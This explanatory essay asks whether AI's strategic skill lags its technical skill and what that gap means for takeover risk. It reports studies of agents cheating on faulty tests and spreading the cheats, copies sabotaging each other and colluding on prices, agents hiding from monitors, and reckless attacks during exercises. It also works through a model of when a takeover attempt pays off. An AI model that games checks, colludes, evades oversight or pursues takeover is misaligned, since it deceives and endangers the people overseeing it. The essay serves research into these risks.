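Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs and shared what they learned on a forum. The agents built tools, specialised and reviewed each other's findings. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while separate agents assigned to particular parts of the code found 21 with about a quarter as much computing. Within those parts, the two methods were about equally efficient. The team's advantage came partly from its freedom to search other parts of the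 code.

The same researchers asked teams of agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. The games ran at unplayable speeds and had baffling controls. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Apparently none of the agents could tell that their game was no fun, although every agent could check whether its code ran.

Choosing a strategy is more like judging the game. Suppose a model prefers the better of two plans 60% of the time, about the best score any model achieved in the *TASTE* study of research proposals. If copies erred independently, a majority of 1,001 of them would almost always be right. But if every copy makes the same choice on each pair, the majority is right only 60% of the time. On pairs that the model tends to get wrong, adding copies makes the majority more likely to choose the worse plan.

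A group of models can fail to pick out the right answer even when one of them gives it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Agreement among models is more informative in mathematics. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a method that uses agreement among different models to choose from 12 candidate answers to each problem. The method did as well as a perfect judge on one maths competition, but on graduate-level science questions it was not clearly better than taking the most common of the 12 answers. Calculation mistakes tend to produce many different wrong answers, whereas a shared misconception leads many models to the same wrong answer.

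Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, give a simple formula for how much the choice matters. If a team's plans have average quality M and its best plan has average quality O, the chosen plan has expected quality

sO + (1 − s)M,

where s is 0 for a random choice and 1 for a perfect one. Say that plans from a mixed group of models average 50 out of 100, the group's best plan averages 80, and the strongest model's plans average 60. Using the group pays only if s exceeds (60 − 50)/(80 − 50), or one third. A selector with poor judgment would do better to take the strongest model's first idea.

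In an experiment on 42 tasks, AI judges picked the best answer from a team of different models, and that answer beat a single model's 81% of the time. When the team was three copies of one model, the picked answer won only 51% of the time. The mixed team's rate fell to 50% when the models voted instead, and to 18% when another model blended their answers. With independent judges, these effects pointed the same way but were less than half as large. Those judges could not tell the three copies' answers apart in any of 756 comparisons, so choosing among them was pointless.

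### Teams can get in their own way

Splitting up the work can also make performance worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with small teams across 260 set-ups, giving both the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent, because agents could study news, company filings and operations separately. In a game about crafting objects, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39–70% worse. One agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns, while a team used much of its computing budget on messages. Across all tasks, the average effect of using a team was about zero.

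These losses may exaggerate the problem, because an AI with millions of copies would not be limited to one agent's budget and because the tests used models from 2025. But extra computing power does not let agents finish the tenth step of a plan before the ninth. In the housing campaign, copies could research all 58 wavering members at once, but the best offer for the last one depends on what the others have already accepted.

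Debate among copies has a similar limit. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimate that thirty debating copies of a small model give about as much variety as 1.2 to 1.8 independent ones. The copies often corrected their answers, but on free-form mathematics they improved about as much after seeing answers to other questions. The benefit seems to have come from thinking again, which a single copy can do. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), reports that discussion improved forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups of copies.

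Newer models are better at pooling what they know. Anthropic's researchers gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and divided the facts so that the evidence all four had favoured the wrong one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train agents for teamwork instead of relying on elaborate instructions, so poor teamwork may soon offer little protection against takeover. But copies trained to cooperate still have the same blind spots, and the training might make them agree even more readily.

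Karnofsky's scenario also requires the copies to pursue the same aim. Anthropic's researchers told three copies of a model to move the same program into a different programming language each, without telling them about each other. The copies quickly assumed the others were obstructing them and sabotaged each other's work with increasingly aggressive software. With Mythos 5, 98% of these conflicts ended in a truce, but in most runs with two older models, the conflict ended by force or never ended. When copies acted as competing shops, they kept prices up together even without a private channel for communicating. Copies therefore seem to cooperate easily when their interests match, but not reliably when people have given them conflicting jobs.

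### How cheating spreads

Copies that learn from each other can also spread bad behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on cheating, using 20,111 agents, with an agent counted again in each round it played. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. It could honestly fail the test, report the test, or cheat by writing code to produce the answer the test required, which the instructions forbade. In the team experiments, agents could read a record of code that teammates had submitted.

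| Situation | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, with an empty record | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A cheat in the record after review by an AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| A new problem with an empty record, after seeing an accepted cheat on the last one | 70% |
| The same new problem, after an empty record on the last one | 32% |
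| In a network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In the same networks, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |

Agents in the first round were told in one sentence that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. That sentence seems to explain the high rate in that round, and it also made agents working alone cheat much more often.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating. In one experiment without labels showing that a cheat had been accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, compared with 12 when one teammate posted a warning and 2 when two teammates did. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

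Vaid used one OpenAI model for about 80% of the agents and planted the first cheat in most experiments. Copying also solved a problem that honest work could not, so the agents may have copied more to get working code than to win a teammate's approval. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, which suggests that whether cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case in which fraudulent proofs spread through a shared library. Ideas also spread among the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that those agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

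This kind of spread could make copies more dangerous without making any of them a better strategist. Once one copy finds a way past a safeguard, thousands can use it within hours. But a bad idea can spread the same way, and many copies may commit to it before any of them discovers the mistake.

### A thousand plans at once

In an online discussion of how AI might take over, one commenter suggested that an AI with a much larger working memory than people have could pursue a thousand plans at once and switch between them, as chess programs seem to do, so it would not need a single clever plan. People need a simple strategy that everyone can remember, such as invading northern France. Another commenter imagined a separate plan for each country, with the same AI secretly advising rival candidates in each.

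The reply was that this assumes planning takes AI little effort. AI agents may be weakest at making plans that last and recovering when they go wrong, so the first dangerous agents might plan less than people do. The models in the Civilization games carried out only about half to two-thirds of the plans they had written down, which supports this reply. Following through would be harder with many plans at once, although separate copies could each look after one.

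The need for secrecy could greatly reduce what an AI gains by trying many plans. Suppose each of a thousand independent plans has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Suppose each plan also has a 1% chance of alerting people, who then stop all the rest. If the plans finish one after another, the chance of a success before the first alarm is 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%. Launching every plan at the same moment might avoid this, but preparing them could still alert people. The plans would also not be fully independent, because copies of one model would probably base many of them on the same mistaken beliefs.

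Repeated attempts are much more likely to succeed when nobody notices the failures. An AI can search its own copy of a widely used program for flaws a million times without alerting anyone, but each official it tries to bribe may report the attempt.

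## How long the gap would last and whether it would be safer

If AI became a great strategist three months after it became a superhuman hacker, its earlier weakness would hardly matter. A delay of ten years would give people time to strengthen their defences, although they might also use that time to hand over control to AI. An assessor can estimate the gap by choosing one threshold for technical skill and another for strategic skill, then calculating the time between the dates when AI reaches each, but different reasonable thresholds give estimates that differ by years.

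### Estimating the gap from forecasting scores

Suppose the technical threshold is beating top mathematicians on new research problems. In June 2026 the best AI scored six out of ten on First Proof, a test of unseen problems. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported that this was below the level of top mathematicians. OpenAI released its 377 results in October, so October 2026 is a reasonable date for the threshold.

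Forecasting is the part of strategy with the best records. In Metaculus's contests, the bot team was 20 points per question behind the professionals in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 behind in spring 2026 and 0.26 behind that summer. If the bots improved steadily between the first two scores, they came within five points around January 2026. AI didn't beat top mathematicians until October 2026, so by this measure the gap is minus nine months, meaning the strategic skill came first.

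Nearly matching people is a low bar, though, because the gap lasts until AI exceeds the best humans. A five-point lead for the bots would be a stricter threshold. They gained about two points a month from mid-May 2025 to late February 2026, but only about 0.24 a month from then until the start of July.

| Strategic threshold | Estimated date | Gap, counting from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Within five points of the professionals | January 2026 | −9 months |
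| Five points ahead, at the faster pace | September 2026 | −1 month |
| Five points ahead, at the slower pace | April 2028 | 18 months |
| Five points ahead, if people are already near the limit of accuracy | Never | Endless |

The slower pace may not be real progress, since Wilson reports a p-value of 0.784 for the change between spring and summer. But a permanent gap like the one in the last row would not be reassuring, because AI would still forecast as well as the best people.

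The length of the gap depends just as much on the choice of technical threshold. Anthropic's test of speeding up training code gives a much earlier date than mathematics does. A skilled human can make the code four times faster, and Claude passed that mark around June 2025 if its speed-up grew by a steady percentage each month between its results of May 2025 and April 2026. On that estimate, AI came within five points of professional forecasters seven months after it passed the technical threshold, rather than nine months before, as the mathematics threshold implies.

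Extrapolation has worked before, at least for AI's skill at forecasting. Alexander notes that people who extended the trend lines had long predicted that AI would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

### Changing the threshold to a political campaign

Now suppose the strategic threshold is running a two-year national campaign as well as the best human team. Nobody has published a series of scores for this, so the assessor needs a substitute, and METR's time horizons are the obvious one. If a campaign takes H hours of skilled work, AI can now handle tasks of h hours, and that figure multiplies by g each year, the wait in years is

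log(H/h)/log g.

Two years of full-time work is about 4,000 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from early 2026, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a large share of spending on computing power.

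| Growth per year | If politics is as easy for AI as software | If AI's time horizon in politics is a tenth as long |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | August 2028 | August 2029 |
| Threefold | Mid-2031 | Mid-2033 |

Counting from October 2026, the gap is now about two to seven years. These dates are rough and probably too early, because time horizons leave out time spent waiting and opponents who fight back with their own AI. The starting figure may also be hard to update, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities METR tracks are getting harder to measure.

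Another problem with the campaign threshold is that testing a two-year campaign takes two years. AI could pass the threshold in 2028, and nobody would have the result until 2030. Someone who relied on the gap for safety could keep doing so after it had closed.

### What would shorten the gap

AI could shorten the gap by helping to invent better ways to train strategic skill. Google DeepMind has given two accounts of how much AI speeds up its research that seem to conflict. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the lab's October safety report on that model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved. But in an interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases.

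According to The News International, the share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from roughly 44% in April to 91% in September, yet about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. More code also doesn't guarantee faster progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes a study in which human review took up the time that coding agents saved. A lab can release model variants quickly without making faster progress overall. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but that these were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth. It adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

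The October finding probably deserves more weight than the interview, because it comes from a formal assessment of the whole research process, and the interview was also publicity for new products. But three of the four models came out after Argon, so the situation may have changed.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that progress has accelerated. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they estimated the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which implies that progress without it would have been about 1.2 times the old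 pace. Counting other developers' models lowers the overall estimate from about 2 times to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

METR measured well-specified tasks, which is an important limitation when estimating the gap. Suppose AI would reach the campaign threshold in five years at the old pace. If strategic and technical progress both double in speed, the wait falls to two and a half years. If only technical progress doubles in speed, the wait is still five years, but AI gains ten years' worth of technical skill in that time. The gap would then last as long as before, but AI would be much more dangerous during it.

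Companies also have a financial incentive to improve AI's strategic skill. Alexander met the founder of a forecasting start-up who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, and another who reported beating the stock market by 25%. Some of that may be luck, but investors don't need many such stories to fund more research into AI judgment. Alexander estimates that general models are only about six months behind specialist products, so the gains spread quickly. A company that could sell a competent AI chief executive would presumably earn far more than one selling forecasts.

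AI that already works as an adviser would also supply data. If 4,000 companies let an AI guide their yearly sales strategy, and each followed one of two pieces of advice assigned at random, the developer would have 4,000 results in a year, more than the 3,120 needed to detect that one piece of advice is slightly better. Few companies would agree to have their strategy chosen at random, and advice that works for one company may stop working once its rivals get it too. Still, deployment could provide far more experience than any human strategist gets in a lifetime.

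### What would lengthen it

Faster research doesn't make people and institutions react faster. Even in forecasting, a new system can't appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard for 50 days, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, though early results on some questions arrive in about ten. If developers needed ten rounds, one after another, of trying a training method, seeing how it turned out and changing it, they would spend 500 days waiting for leaderboard results, or about 100 days if they relied on the early ones.

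- With 50-day forecasts, ten rounds take about 16 months.
- With eight-month campaigns like the one for the housing bill, they take almost seven years.
- With two-year campaigns, they take 20 years.

Running more campaigns at once would not shorten a round, and simulated negotiations can replace only some of those campaigns. People will also behave differently once they know AI advisers are widespread, so some of what a model learned in the first round will be out of date by the third.

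Slow feedback is the best reason to expect AI's skill at long campaigns to lag behind its technical skill for years. It is a weak reason to expect a gap that long in forecasting or short conversations, where feedback is quick. Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so they may be overestimating how long the gap would last.

### Why a clumsy AI might be safer

Clumsy agents get caught, and people can learn from what they did. In October 2026 Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by Claude, which had given Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications on a government website. AI Forecast Ledger notes that the company responded by cutting its internal evaluations off from the live internet. A better strategist with bad aims would not have given Anthropic that reason to act. But the warnings help only if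 developers fix the cause and not just the visible behaviour.

A weak strategist may also have less reason to try to take over. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists conditions an AI would have to meet to seek takeover rationally. It must be able to plan, let plans drive its behaviour, stick to them, and consider takeover among its options. It must also care about outcomes in the world, far enough ahead for a takeover to help bring them about. Finally, its incentives must favour the attempt, which depends on how much it would gain by succeeding, what it is unwilling to do along the way, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be without taking over.

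In a simplified version, let S be the value the AI puts on a successful takeover after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the means, F the value of a failed attempt, and B the value of its best peaceful option. An attempt with probability p of success is worth pS + (1 − p)F, which is more than B only if

p > (B − F)/(S − F).

With S = 100, F = 0 and B = 60, the AI needs more than a 60% chance of success. If people raise B to 90 by making its peaceful option more attractive, it needs more than 90%. But if B is only 10 because the AI expects its developers to delete it soon, an 11% chance is enough.

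Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk depends heavily on assuming that takeover would be very easy and that many different routes would work. An AI in that position can ignore the consequences of failure, and if it is unwilling to lie or kill, it can pick a route that avoids what it counts as lying or killing. An AI with only one or two promising routes can't do this so easily. Poor strategy could therefore reduce the danger in two ways, by lowering the AI's chance of success and by leaving fewer ways around its scruples. Models that abandon their plans as often as the Civilization players did might also fail the requirement to stick to a plan.

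One commenter on Carlsmith's analysis argued that even a powerful AI might prefer to earn its influence by selling its work, since wars are wasteful and other AIs would resist. Someone else replied that this is little comfort to people who worry about AI taking over by any means, peaceful or not. Technical brilliance raises B, because a superb programmer can earn a lot honestly, but it also raises p where a takeover would depend mainly on hacking.

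### Why it might not be

Carlsmith assumes that the AI judges its chances fairly well, but a poor strategist may not. If it believes it has a 70% chance of taking over when the real figure is 5%, it will try when a better strategist would hold back. Most such attempts would fail and give people a warning, but an attack on a power grid can kill people even if it has no chance of leading to takeover. Some agents may not weigh their chances at all. The Claude models that attacked real systems during exercises were reckless and had no plan to gain power, so lowering their chance of gaining it would not have deterred them.

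The other danger is that people may trust AI too much. A company whose AI has proved famous theorems may ask the same AI whether to release its successor, although skill at proving theorems is poor evidence of skill at making that decision.

Competition makes this worse. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that as AI improves, it becomes uncompetitive and infeasible not to defer to it on more and more decisions. The paper recommends handing over management of AI risk only once AI is slightly more capable than it needs to be to automate safety research, its implementation and strategy. During the gap, AI might be good enough for most of the research and implementation but not for the strategy. People should still wait by that standard, but they would already be under strong pressure to hand over.

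Whether the gap is safer depends a lot on who makes the strategic decisions. It is probably safer if people keep making them and use AI's technical skill to secure their computers and study later AI systems. If people hand these decisions to AI early, its weak judgment becomes a separate hazard.

### Making AI a better strategist on purpose

In February 2026, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, proposed in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* that people deliberately make AI better at strategy. An AI that was skilled enough at strategy might realise that rapid self-improvement is too dangerous until AI is good enough at alignment, philosophy and strategy. It could then help people agree on a pause and carry it out.

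Dai had hoped to improve AI's philosophical reasoning, but came to think this might be too hard. High-level strategy has some of the same difficulties, since there is little real-world feedback and training depends on human judges. But it may be easier to improve, because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is, and developers can build up to it from simpler kinds of strategy that they already know how to train.

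Others have suggested that AI should refuse to work on making AI more capable. Dai objects that AI, like many people, may not be a good enough strategist to decide to refuse, and that companies could treat refusal as misbehaviour and train it away. Dai proposes that AI persuade and advise people instead of defying them.

Dai raises the most serious objection, which is that better strategy could make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. Suppose, using invented numbers, that better strategy cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points if the AI is aligned and raises it by 20 points if it isn't. If q is the chance that the AI is aligned, the proposal reduces risk only when 5q > 20(1 − q), so q must be above 80%. If the benefit and harm were equal, q would only have to be above 50%. Developers have no reliable way to measure q, and a misaligned AI that got better at strategy would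 also get better at seeming aligned.

Several commenters doubted that lack of strategic insight is the real obstacle. One pointed out that many people already see that building superintelligence now is unwise but can't coordinate the world to stop it. That commenter expected AI to succeed in refusing mostly in cases where it had already taken over. Another worried that companies would successfully use RL to bias AI against accurate assessments of the risk. A third thought ordinary good reasoning would be enough, since an AI could notice that experts disagree sharply about whether alignment is on track and recommend slowing down for that reason.

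An AI might also conclude that it could improve itself a lot without much danger to itself, and its interests would then diverge from humanity's. Even excellent advice changes nothing if rivals don't trust it. According to one reply, strategic competence will probably improve anyway along with general ability, and the neglected work is building the audits and institutions that would let many groups trust the same advice. A more cautious alternative is to build tools that make groups of people better strategists. Those tools could still help anyone who wants to misuse AI, but they leave the decisions with people.

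Dai's proposal looks worthwhile for someone who is already confident that near-human AI is aligned and mainly fears what comes after it. But if near-human AI might be misaligned, adopting the proposal would remove one of the few protections the gap might offer.

### Signs to track

An evaluator can't observe the end of the gap directly, but several changes would suggest that it is closing or becoming more dangerous.

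- AI takes a clear lead over top forecasters, especially on questions about what would happen if someone acted differently. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would make its comparison fairer. Questions that resolve after a year or more would be particularly useful, since Good Judgment objects that Metaculus's are all short-term.
- An AI runs a real business profitably for a year, among customers who try to cheat it, without people rewriting its procedures.
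- The research projects that AI picks turn out better than those that experts pick.
- AI begins to make major contributions to training new models on its own. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.
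- Results on manipulation and loss of control worsen from one safety report to the next. Google DeepMind assessed both for Gemini 4 Argon, and an evaluator could ask it to repeat the same tests on later models.
- Organisations leave more slow-feedback decisions to AI and overrule it less often. A company could keep a log of both.
- Agents start trying to hide from people as well as from automated checks. A fall in reported incidents could mean that agents are behaving better or hiding better. To tell which, evaluators can stage incidents and count how many the monitors catch. If monitors catch half of the staged incidents and report ten real ones, about 20 probably happened, and more if real agents hide better than the staged ones.
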